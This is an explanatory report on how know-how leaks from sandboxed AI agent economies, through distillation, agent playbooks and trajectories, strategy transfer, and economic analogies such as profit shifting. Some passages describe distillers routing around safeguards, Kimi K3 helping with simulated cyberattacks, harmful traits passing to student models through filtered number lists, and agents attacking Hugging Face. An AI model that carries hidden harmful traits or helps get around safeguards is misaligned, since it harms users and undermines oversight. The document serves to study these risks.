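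OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result supports this conclusion for distillers who can use a lot of computing per answer. For everyone else, it suggests that the material any customer receives trains a student about as well as the exact traces do, once the student has had further training. Both students learned from the teacher model, so the experiment measures what exact traces add, not how distillation compares with having no teacher.

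Anthropic makes the broader claim, based on its own research, that distillation can substantially improve a student model with fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories collected. It also says the student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. These claims are hard to assess without numbers. If they are right, an operator who removed every sensitive topic from its agents' outputs might still export some of the ability to work on those topics.

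The best-known test of an allegedly distilled model came in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Kimi K3. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Anthropic's Fable. The two bodies used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results, along with those of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

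| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the test. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

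The Decoder thinks these scores fit the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see few good examples of such work and might match Claude in other areas but lag in this one. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have had fewer chips or less interest in the subject. The Decoder's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that cyber ability transfers through unrelated exchanges.

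The institutes' test measured what Kimi K3 can do, so it could not show where those abilities came from. Comparing it with GLM-5.2 doesn't help, because that model's developer, Zhipu, faces the same accusation. Isolating the effect of distillation would require training two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained on Claude's outputs, and only Moonshot could do that for Kimi K3.

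### Traits in unrelated data

In all these cases, the student learned from outputs that had some connection to the ability. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, reports that a model can also pick up a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

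Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained another teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful advice on other subjects. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same base model or very similar ones. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. The researchers also proved that if the student and teacher start with identical weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

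Most of the experiments concerned preferences and attitudes, which are simpler than a delivery routine. In one small test, a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs for random noise correctly identified more than half of a set of handwritten digits, compared with about a tenth for guessing. It is still unknown whether a large model could learn a complicated professional skill this way.

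A carrier that trains its own model on the pilot's schedules probably has little risk of picking up hidden traits if its model comes from a different family than the one that produced them. But many agents run on the same few commercial models, and a firm could easily train one copy on the outputs of another. The trained copy might then pick up habits that no reviewer had noticed, because reviewers can't see them in the numbers.

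### Defences and their measured effect

Providers look for distillation in patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one narrow task. They can't recognise it from a single request, since a request for careful data analysis looks the same whoever sends it. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to OKDIARIO. It is unclear how much distillation this prevents. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group.

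Stricter safeguards on one model can also lead copiers to switch to another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity work from Fable and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose protections they thought were weaker. Zhipu could still get some of what it wanted from those models.

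Tighter checks also inconvenience honest customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies monitor for misuse with mixed success and have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

Companies put much of their effort into protecting reasoning traces. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. According to OpenAI, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports.

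These are large improvements, even considering that OpenAI designed both the defences and the test. But the test measured how often attackers saw the reasoning, not how much a student learned. Zhang and colleagues show that hiding traces has not been enough to keep others from copying a model's reasoning ability. OpenAI's own experiment supports this, because the student that never saw the exact traces still won at most levels of computing power.

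Another approach is to show the trace but alter it so that student models learn badly from it. The difficulty is keeping the trace useful to the customer. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) criticise two earlier methods. One often produces ungrammatical text with needlessly repeated words, and the other produces sentences that look normal but are very hard to follow. Both also rely on a stand-in for the student model, although a provider seldom knows what kind of model a distiller will train. Distillers who notice the damage can discard the altered traces or change how they collect them.

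Hartman and colleagues propose changing as little as possible. They consider a provider that adds random noise to the scores from which a model picks its tokens. If the noise has an average squared size of *σ²* at each of *k* tokens, then

*average divergence ≤ kσ²/2,*

where the divergence measures how far the altered output departs from what the model would otherwise have produced. Altering 20 tokens instead of 2,000 lowers this ceiling by a factor of 100.

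Their own method, TraceGuard, alters a few sentences that steer the reasoning, such as those where the model changes its plan or suspects a mistake, and doesn't use noise. They report that students learned less from these traces than from untouched ones, and that the text stayed coherent. But a customer who reads the trace to check the answer would get a false account of how the model reached it. Summaries have a milder form of the same fault, since they can leave out important steps or include steps the model never took.

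None of this would help the pilot's agent much, because it sells schedules and the carrier's student model can learn from those alone. The operator could alter the schedules too, perhaps by having some vans leave a few minutes late, but honest customers would then be paying for worse deliveries.

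## Skills and strategies that agents learn inside and carry out

A carrier that distils the pilot's agent has to buy thousands of schedules first. It could get the same know-how more directly if the agent's owner withdrew the agent from the pilot and put it to work for the carrier. If the owner has already redeemed every credit, the agent leaves with an empty account, but it takes a two-page playbook of about thirty rules that it wrote as its schedules succeeded or failed. The ledger records the closure of the account but not the transfer of the playbook.

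These rules include waiting seven minutes on weekdays and bidding for charging slots just before midnight, when the pilot cancels unspent credits. The waiting rule could help any carrier that works on similar streets, but the midnight rule is useless outside the pilot. The value that leaves with the playbook depends on how many of its rules work elsewhere and whether agents other than its author can use them.

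### Weights, playbooks and trajectories

An agent's learning may be stored in its model's weights, in a written memory or in trajectories, which are full records of its observations, actions and results on each task. The owner changes the weights by training the model further, often with reinforcement learning over many attempts. With a written memory, the agent learns without changing the weights. It writes down lessons and reads them before later tasks, much as it would read a skill file, except that the lessons come from its own experience. Trajectories accumulate even if nobody plans to teach an agent with them, because the software that runs an agent usually logs what it does.

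| | Rough size | Who holds it | If the agent shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 60 gigabytes for 30 billion parameters at two bytes each | Whoever ran the training, or the company whose training service they used | Anyone with a copy of the file can run it |
| Written memory | Two pages to a short novel | The agent's owner, or a company that hosts the memory | Another agent can read it |
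| Trajectories | Tens of kilobytes per task | The owner, and often the operator and the model's provider | Another model can train on them |

The range for written memory, 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, comes from the learned texts in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026).

Removing the agent therefore doesn't remove the value as long as somebody has the file. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes one example, a commercial memory service called Spark. An agent that uses Spark keeps nothing between sessions. It writes its lessons to a server, where every agent connected to the same memory can read them. If the pilot's operator expelled the scheduling agent, agents in other cities could still read its lessons.

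Trajectories are tedious to read but more complete than a playbook. A developer can fine-tune another model on the successful ones, as in distillation, without sending the agent any new requests. Trajectories are also more likely to contain details that a playbook would omit, such as customers' addresses.

### From one job to a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory method simple enough for the scheduling agent to use almost unchanged. The agents in the paper browsed websites and fixed software bugs.

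The agent attempts a task, such as planning Tuesday's deliveries, and the software saves a record of the attempt. The same model then reads the record and labels the attempt a success or a failure, without seeing a correct answer. It also extracts up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. If Tuesday went badly because a van carrying frozen food waited at a depot, the lesson might be to load frozen parcels last.

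The software adds the lessons to a file, along with the task and the original trajectory. When a new task arrives, the software converts its description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the earlier task with the most similar numbers and puts that task's lessons into the agent's instructions. So before planning a Thursday with many frozen parcels, the agent would read the lessons from Tuesday.

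In one published example, a user asked an online shop's agent for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from earlier work, it opened the full order history and found the correct date.

The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. In one set of shopping tasks it was right 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates. Success on those tasks rose from 39.0% without memory to 49.7% when the agent had the lessons from one earlier task, but only to 44.4% when it had the lessons from four.

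### What the lessons add, and what they cost

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, build a longer playbook. One copy of a model attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns those lessons into short separate entries. Ordinary software merges the entries into the playbook, so no model has to rewrite the whole text. The researchers had seen a model using an earlier method condense a memory of 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was worse than with no memory at all.

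In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), Cai, Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each of 100 mathematics problems five times. Whenever some attempts succeeded and others failed, the model compared them and wrote down what had made the difference. After three rounds it had 48 lessons. The instructions limited each lesson to 32 words, which would make about 1,500 words in all, although some of the published lessons are longer.

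| Study | Model | Test | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web browsing | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Web browsing | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tasks in everyday apps | 42.4% | 59.4% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Financial analysis | 69.1% | 81.9% |
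| Cai and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 2024 competition mathematics | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 2025 competition mathematics | 67.9% | 73.3% |

These gains took little extra compute or money. Ouyang and colleagues' method used about 4.3% more tokens per task than an agent without memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues spent $2.90 on tokens in one of their finance tests, and the 48 mathematics lessons cost about $18 and took six hours.

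Cai and colleagues compare the $18 they spent on the lessons with the roughly $10,000 it costs to train the weights of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, by a method called ReTool. This comparison makes the lessons look better than they are, because ReTool raised its model's score on the 2024 problems from 29.6% to 67.0%, while the lessons added 2.7 points to a much larger model that already scored higher. A few pages of lessons can improve a capable model but cannot replace one. Using lessons in the same way slightly lowered the score of a weaker model, QwQ-32B, on web searches.

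The lessons also have to come from practice. When the model wrote lessons without attempting the problems, its mathematics scores fell slightly. Li and colleagues found much the same for skills their agents wrote before anyone had solved the task. Misleading feedback can also make a playbook harmful. In one finance test where the agent never saw the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Agents in a delivery pilot may well write better playbooks than most, because they get plenty of reliable feedback on whether vans arrive on time.

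### Lessons in another agent's hands

If the scheduling agent moves to the carrier, its lessons only have to work on new tasks, but if the carrier gets the playbook without the agent, those lessons may also have to work for a different model.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these conditions with GPT-5 mini on six sets of programming tasks. For each set, the agent could read only memories from the other five. It solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with raw trajectories and 56.0% with short, general insights. The most useful memories concerned working habits, such as checking a result before submitting it. The detail about other tasks in the trajectories sometimes distracted the agent, and on one set trajectories lowered its score from 31.5% to 27.0%. The agent read the trajectories but wasn't trained on them, so the result doesn't establish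 how well they would train a model.

Tablan and colleagues tested transfer between models with simulated bank customers. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each built up a memory over 97 tasks, and then each model read the other's. With the other model's memory, Mistral's success rate was 22.4 percentage points higher than with no memory, and Claude's was 6.6 points higher. But the model writing the memory saw the verified solution after each failure, and the reader was tested on the same 97 tasks, so the memory partly contained the answers. All three researchers also work for the company that makes Spark. The experiment shows that one model can use another's notes, but it is weak evidence that the notes would help with unfamiliar customers.

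The notes an agent writes record what it had to learn, so they may be incomplete for an agent that lacks its other abilities. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra kept notes while it controlled a simulated robot. With those notes, the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate. But Astra always closed the robot's gripper fully on an object it was lifting, so it never wrote a lesson about doing this, and the weaker models didn't pick up the habit.

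Notes can also include habits that suit only the model that wrote them. *MemCollab* (2026) reports that simply handing one model's memory to another can lower performance, because these habits are mixed up with the useful lessons. *XferAgent* (2026) found something similar on GAIA, a test of general research questions. Its own method of passing experience between agents raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 48.2% to 52.2%, but with every competing memory method, the model scored lower than it did with no memory.

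A carrier with a stolen playbook would therefore have a real chance of gaining from it, but the gain would be much less certain than with a working program. With little effort, it can improve its odds by testing the rules on last month's orders and keeping the rules that save fuel.

### Strategies that fit only their own market

The strategies an agent takes out of an economy may include bargaining tactics as well as delivery rules. Researchers have trained agents to bargain in simulated markets and then changed the conditions, which gives some idea of how well such tactics work in new settings.

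Several results suggest that agents can use a learned strategy outside the setting where they learned it. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter buyer negotiated with a GPT-5.4 seller it had not faced in training. The buyer earned a reward of 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer and −0.274 for the same model before training. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a trained seller outperformed the best untrained competitor in all six markets that differed from its training market.

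But learning one kind of negotiation can make an agent worse at another. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on one of six negotiation tasks at a time and tested it on the other five. Training on job interviews improved its results on four of them. Training on arranging calendars lowered its average score on the other tasks by 0.06, with large drops in job interviews and in haggling over second-hand goods. Skills transferred best between tasks with a similar structure.

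*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) found two failures that closed training could easily hide and that a test with a single opponent would not have revealed. One negotiator had practised only in isolated pairs, and the share of negotiations in which it found a match collapsed when rivals competed with it for scarce customers. Training the same design against rivals fixed that problem, but the resulting negotiator failed because some of the numbers it received in use had different values from those it had seen in training.

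These tests were all run in simulation, so even the successful strategies only moved from one artificial market to another. A real carrier's suppliers may refuse to deal with a bot, remember how it behaved last month or phone a competitor. The pilot's agents would also learn in a market where credits expire at midnight and the other agents may all run on the same model. Their delivery rules will probably transfer better than their credit-market tactics, because the rules depend on streets and customers, which exist in every city.

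A narrow strategy can also do more damage when it is trained into a model's weights than when it is written in a playbook. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B answered 18.3% of a set of web-search questions after ReTool's mathematics training, down from 31.9% before. A carrier can delete an unwanted rule from a playbook, but it can't remove a habit from the weights that way.

### An engineer who changes employer

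Firms lose know-how when people leave. In *Productivity Spillovers Across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), Stoyanov and Zubanov followed workers who moved between Danish manufacturers. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later, with a gain equivalent to 0.35% a year for the average firm. The gain was larger when the new employees were more skilled or better educated. It would not appear in the accounts of the firms those employees had left.

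Some of what makes people good at their jobs also stays behind when they leave. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star Wall Street stock analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and that the decline lasted at least five years. It was sharpest for analysts who moved alone or joined a less capable firm, which suggests that their success had partly depended on colleagues and resources. Similarly, the scheduling agent may have done well partly because the pilot gave it accurate traffic data that the carrier doesn't have.

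Employers try to limit such losses with non-compete agreements, which bar workers from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an old antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there changed jobs about 8% less often afterward, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce the agreements. Non-competes slow the spread of knowledge by restricting people, and also stop workers from taking better jobs. California has long refused to enforce them, and some scholars credit that policy with part of Silicon Valley's success.

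An operator could write a similar clause into the pilot's terms, but it would have to restrict copies of the agent as well as forbid the agent to leave. An engineer can't work full-time for two rivals, so her old employer notices when she leaves and her new one has to outbid it. Her salary therefore reflects part of the value of what she knows. But an agent's owner can leave one copy in the pilot and run fifty others for outside carriers.

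Unlike an employer, the operator can also read an agent's written memory and erase part of it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that a readable playbook allows selective unlearning, for instance when privacy law requires someone to delete a fact. The operator could remove the waiting rule from the agent's playbook and let the agent go, which would be less restrictive than a non-compete agreement. This works only if the operator controls every copy of the playbook and the agent has not learned the rule in its weights, where nobody can simply look it up and delete it.

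The operator would also have to erase the trajectories. Ouyang and colleagues' method stores each lesson in the same file as the record it came from. If the operator erased only the rules, the owner could have a model read the remaining six months of delivery records and write much the same playbook again, probably for a few dollars.

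## Whether the unpaid channels are the main ones

No published study appears to have measured what outsiders gain from an agent economy by each route, paid and unpaid. Without that measurement, an operator can't tell whether playbooks and trajectories carry much of the value that leaves, even by erasing them all. The closest studies measure agents' payments, or what people gain from AI outside any agent economy. The rest of the evidence comes from human economies.

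### What researchers have counted in agent economies

The most carefully audited agent economy is probably a simulated town. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a model of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, where they earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. Money could enter or leave only through two recorded outside accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. At each of 41,328 simulated hours across 91 runs, the total amount of money matched the sum of the agents' balances exactly.

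These accounts record rupees but not anything the agents learned, which may not have been much. When Regmi and colleagues removed the agents' memories in some runs, none of the outcomes they measured changed detectably, although they had too few matched runs to notice a small effect.

Real payments between agents are harder to audit. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base over 280 days ending in June 2026. About 54% of that value was fictitious, because the payer was paying itself or the money only circulated within a closed group of accounts. That leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine trade, and they could show that only $187,861 of it reached a service they could name.

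Faking demand is cheap because intermediaries pay the transaction fees, which came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. x402 payments are also hard to identify because they look the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of their type (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which also covers Base but sets different limits, counts 11.64 million payments worth only $639,049.

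Nobody can calculate the unpaid share of outflow, because even the paid part is so uncertain. If the $187,861 were all that agents spent in nine months, a single copied program that saved twenty firms $10,000 each would be worth more to outsiders than all those purchases, but mainly because the paid market is still so small.

The closest estimate of what people gain from AI beyond what they pay comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026 they asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50. With 115.3 million adult users, this gives

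*$124.50 × 12 × 115.3 million ≈ $172 billion a year.*

They compare this with $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide, a twelfth as much. The comparison is rough because the revenue figure comes from a July 2025 forecast, and people may answer differently when they won't actually lose their chatbot. The average also depends heavily on a minority who value the tools very highly. The median user would accept about $11, and if everyone would accept that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. On the other hand, 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the true average could be higher than $124.50.

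Even if the $172 billion figure is right, it measures a gain that people get through the companies' own services, where the companies can count users and charge them. A quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription. So large unpaid benefits can come through a channel that a payment monitor covers.

A theoretical paper, *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (2026), gives another reason to expect this. Nobody can tell how well some products suit a given customer until that customer has used them. Each sale then produces knowledge that neither side had before, and later buyers may benefit from it. In the delivery pilot, one carrier is the first to pay for schedules during a snowstorm, and other carriers can learn from its experience whether the agent copes with snow. The paper models this effect but doesn't estimate its size in any real market.

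### What innovators keep in human economies

In the best-known estimate of its kind, the economist William Nordhaus concluded that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total social value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001. An innovator who finds a cheaper way to make something can hold the price steady and keep the savings as profit, or lower the price and pass the savings on to customers. If innovators kept most of the savings, profits should rise sharply when productivity does. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) bases its estimate on how closely profits followed productivity in the data.

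He estimates that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first and lose roughly a fifth of their remaining share each year as rivals catch up. After five years, they would keep about 2.3% of that year's gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite his overall result as around 3%. The exact number depends on how one separates profits due to innovation from ordinary profits, but even several times his overall figure of 2.2% would be a small share.

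The other 97.8% includes the consumer surplus of customers who paid, such as the carrier that bought the $500 description of the scheduling routine, so it can't all be counted as value leaving through unpaid channels. Nordhaus's result is good evidence that a payment record understates value, but it doesn't measure how often value leaves without a payment.

Research on spillovers between firms comes closer to that question. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated that spending on research and development returned about 55% a year to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the work with 1,985 American firms instead of 705 and with data up to 2015. It estimated that an extra dollar of research returned about 58% a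 year to society and 14% to the firm.

To work out which firms could learn from each other, the researchers compared the kinds of technology they patent. Let *Tᵢ* be a list of the shares of firm *i*'s patents that fall in each of 426 technology classes. The closeness of firms *i* and *j* is

*TECHᵢⱼ = TᵢTⱼ′ / √[(TᵢTᵢ′)(TⱼTⱼ′)],*

where *TᵢTⱼ′* means multiplying the two firms' shares class by class and adding up the results. Two firms with identical shares score 1, and two with no class in common score 0. If one firm has all its patents in routing software and another has half there and half in batteries, they score about 0.71. A research stock of $100 million at the first firm then adds $71 million to the pool of outside knowledge that the second can draw on.

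A competitor's research can also hurt a firm by taking its customers, so the researchers separately measured how much firms sell in the same industries. To check that one firm's research was causing another's gains, they used changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to demand for either firm's products. They found that competitors' research did harm firms, but by less than shared technology helped them.

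The method can't show how the knowledge spread. An engineer may have changed jobs, or a rival may have read a patent or taken a product apart. Some firms may have paid for a licence. Even if paid deals accounted for half of the 44-point gap between the two returns, the remaining 22 points would exceed the original firm's 14. Unpaid spillovers could therefore well be the main channel, at least among listed American firms that hold patents.

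It is uncertain whether agent economies would resemble those firms. Patents are public by law, but an operator can keep its routines secret, which should reduce spillovers. However, an agent can load a copied skill file in seconds, while a rival's engineers may need months to understand and build on a patent. The open-source valuation also suggests that free copies can bring large gains, though the programmers meant others to use their code.

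### When people work around payment rules

A boundary around payments could cause more value to leave unpaid, because it would give owners a reason to avoid payments. Many governments have tried something similar with capital controls, which restrict cross-border investment but leave most trade in goods free.

Suppose a firm in mainland China wants to bring in $50,000 that capital controls would block. It ships goods worth $100,000 to a partner in Hong Kong and invoices the partner for $150,000. The bank handles what looks like an ordinary export payment, and the extra $50,000 arrives with it.

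The mainland and Hong Kong each record the same trade, so researchers can compare the two sets of figures. In *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion*, Liu, Sheng and Wang (2020) found that the difference followed the spread between the yuan's mainland and offshore exchange rates, as one would expect if firms were faking trade to profit from the spread. They also found suspicious patterns in the digits of reported values. According to a 2021 abstract of the same title, their model predicts more over-reporting for products where firms run little risk of being caught, and the data fit this prediction.

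*Currency Carry Trade by Trucks* presents evidence that firms sent goods out of mainland China and reimported them to profit from interest-rate differences between currencies. *Interest Arbitrage under Capital Controls* finds that Chinese firms also reported re-exports that never happened, using letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay for a shipment.

One December, the mainland reported $46 billion of exports to Hong Kong, while Hong Kong recorded $23.7 billion of imports from the mainland, according to AJOT's *China fake trade doubts revived as Hong Kong discrepancy widens*. Evading capital controls is only one reason for such gaps. Ferrantino, Liu and Wang studied China's direct exports to the United States and found strong evidence that firms were dodging value-added tax, but only indirect evidence that they were evading capital controls.

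In these cases, closing one payment route pushed money into another. The payments still appeared in bank and customs records, with a false price or a fictitious shipment attached, and researchers could find the problem because two customs offices had recorded the same trade. If the scheduling routine leaves the pilot as a copy, no second office has a record to compare.

The pilot's operator should still expect some diversion. If it bans redemption, an owner with $5,000 in credits might give a carrier the routine for free and collect dollars from it under a separate consulting contract, so that what would have been recorded as a sale looks like a gift. The ban would not affect an agent that gives things away without seeking payment, such as the OpenAI model that published its discovery on GitHub.

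### Ideas that firms sell to themselves

Multinational companies face a problem more like the operator's, though they usually cause it themselves. A company might develop an algorithm in a high-tax country and sell it cheaply to a subsidiary in a tax haven. The subsidiary then charges the rest of the group royalties for using it, which moves the profit to the tax haven.

An agent's owner could do the same by selling the scheduling routine to its own affiliate outside the pilot for $500. If the affiliate then licensed it to twenty carriers for $15,000 each, it would take in $300,000, but the pilot's ledger would record only the $500 sale.

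Gidron, Wier and Zucman's *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* estimates that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion of profits to tax havens in 2023, or 34% of all the profits they booked outside their home countries. The estimates come from comparing foreign and local firms in each haven. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms booked about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while local firms booked about 50 cents. If foreign firms would otherwise have been as profitable as local ones, then about $7.50 of every $8 came from somewhere else.

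Payment records support the estimate. For 2015, this method gives $616 billion in shifted profits, close to the $649 billion in unusually high royalties, fees and interest payments to havens. Intellectual property accounts for only part of the total, because companies also shift profits through loans within the group and by mispricing ordinary goods. Gidron and colleagues don't give separate totals for the three.

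Tax authorities usually respond with the arm's-length principle, under which related companies must charge each other what they would charge a stranger. This works fairly well for steel, which has a market price, but not for an algorithm the company has never offered to anyone else. The company also knows far more than the tax office about what the algorithm will earn. Since 1986, US law has therefore required the price of transferred intellectual property to be commensurate with the income it produces, so the tax office can use later earnings to challenge a low price.

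An operator could put a similar clause in the pilot's terms and claim part of whatever the routine later earns. To enforce it, the operator would need to see the affiliate's books. Even tax offices, which can legally demand such records, have trouble with this.

Governments have therefore also adopted rules that don't depend on finding the right price. In 2017, the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals' profits. It began to take effect in 2024, although in 2026 they exempted companies based in the US from parts of it. A minimum tax reduces how much a company can gain by moving its algorithm, even if it sets a very low price for the sale.

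The results so far are modest. *Global Profit Shifting, 1975-2019* (Wier and Zucman, 2022), an earlier edition of the series, found that the share of profits in havens stayed constant from 2015 to 2019. In the newer figures, the share was 36% in 2015 and 34% in 2023, after mostly rising for decades. The recent fall came entirely from American companies. Among other companies, the share rose from 27% in 2018 to 31% in 2023. Gidron and colleagues think the new rules helped but say they can't prove it.

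Better disclosure has also made the remaining profit shifting easier to see. New US accounting rules require listed companies to report separately how foreign taxes affect their tax bills. Leddy reports in *Disclosures Show US Corporations Cut Tax Bills by Billions Last Year* that the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for tax reform, used these disclosures to calculate that forty US corporations saved more than $11.5 billion in 2025 by using tax havens. Auditors who can see both sides of a transaction can therefore learn a great deal from payments, even when the original sale price was nonsense.

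### Why an operator might still watch money first

Financial crises spread mostly through debts. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, showed how a run can start. Suppose an outside lender holds $100,000 in customer deposits. It keeps $10,000 in cash and has lent the other $90,000 to agents in the pilot, with repayment due next year. If it had to sell those loans today, it would get half their value.

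The lender can serve the few customers who need cash in a normal week, but if everyone asks at once, it can raise only $55,000. A customer who expects the others to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first, even if every agent would have repaid its loan, and the resulting run can ruin people who don't know about the pilot.

A copied routine can't cause a run, because copying it creates no debt that many firms could call in at once. Runs require such debts, so rules on who may lend to agents, accept their credits as collateral or promise to redeem them would address the danger directly.

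When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, the dollar-pegged token that agents use for most x402 payments. USDC fell below 90 cents and recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. That crisis spread from the human economy to the token, but a crisis could also spread from an agent economy to the human one through financial claims.

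It is less clear how readily shocks would spread among agents. When Regmi and colleagues raised tourist arrivals in their town from one every two hours to six an hour, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but wages barely moved. The agents also spent only 3–4% of a cash gift, compared with 20–50% for human households. Such agents would pass on a boom slowly, but a panic could still spread quickly because they would only have to withdraw their money.

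Copied strategies can contribute to a crisis too. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggest in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one large fund sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against the others. This could happen even if the funds owed each other nothing, but many had borrowed to invest, which made their losses worse. If a trading strategy leaked from a sandbox to a hundred outside funds, the operator's limits on credits would not stop those funds from all selling at once.

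A perimeter also offers less protection as the agent economy grows. Tomašev and colleagues point out that insulation depends on the share of economic activity that passes through the sandbox. If half a city's shops relied on the pilot for deliveries, its collapse would leave them with empty shelves even if none of them held any credits.

The other argument for watching money is that stolen knowledge is seldom worth much to a thief until it produces income, and income leaves records. A carrier that steals the routine still has to deliver parcels and send bills. A company that sells a stolen program needs customers and a bank account. An investigator who missed the copying may therefore catch the thief later, much as tax inspectors sometimes catch people whose spending doesn't match their declared income.

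### Income that arrives late, or never

A dispute between two makers of two-way radios shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. In 2008, the Chinese company Hytera hired engineers from Motorola who brought thousands of confidential files with them, which Hytera used to develop its own digital radios. Motorola sued in 2017, and in 2020 a Chicago jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the court later reduced. Hytera's sales records helped establish how much it had earned from the stolen knowledge.

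But those records were in Hytera's accounts, and they showed only radio sales. The money came years after the theft, from customers who had no connection to it. Motorola had to show that Hytera had copied its files before anyone could use the sales figures to value the copying. The pilot's operator would have even less evidence, because a carrier's whole gain may be a lower fuel bill.

The argument from income fails altogether when someone uses a capability directly. A government that steals a method for breaking codes has no reason to sell it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned from each other and used what they learned within days, without having to earn anything first.

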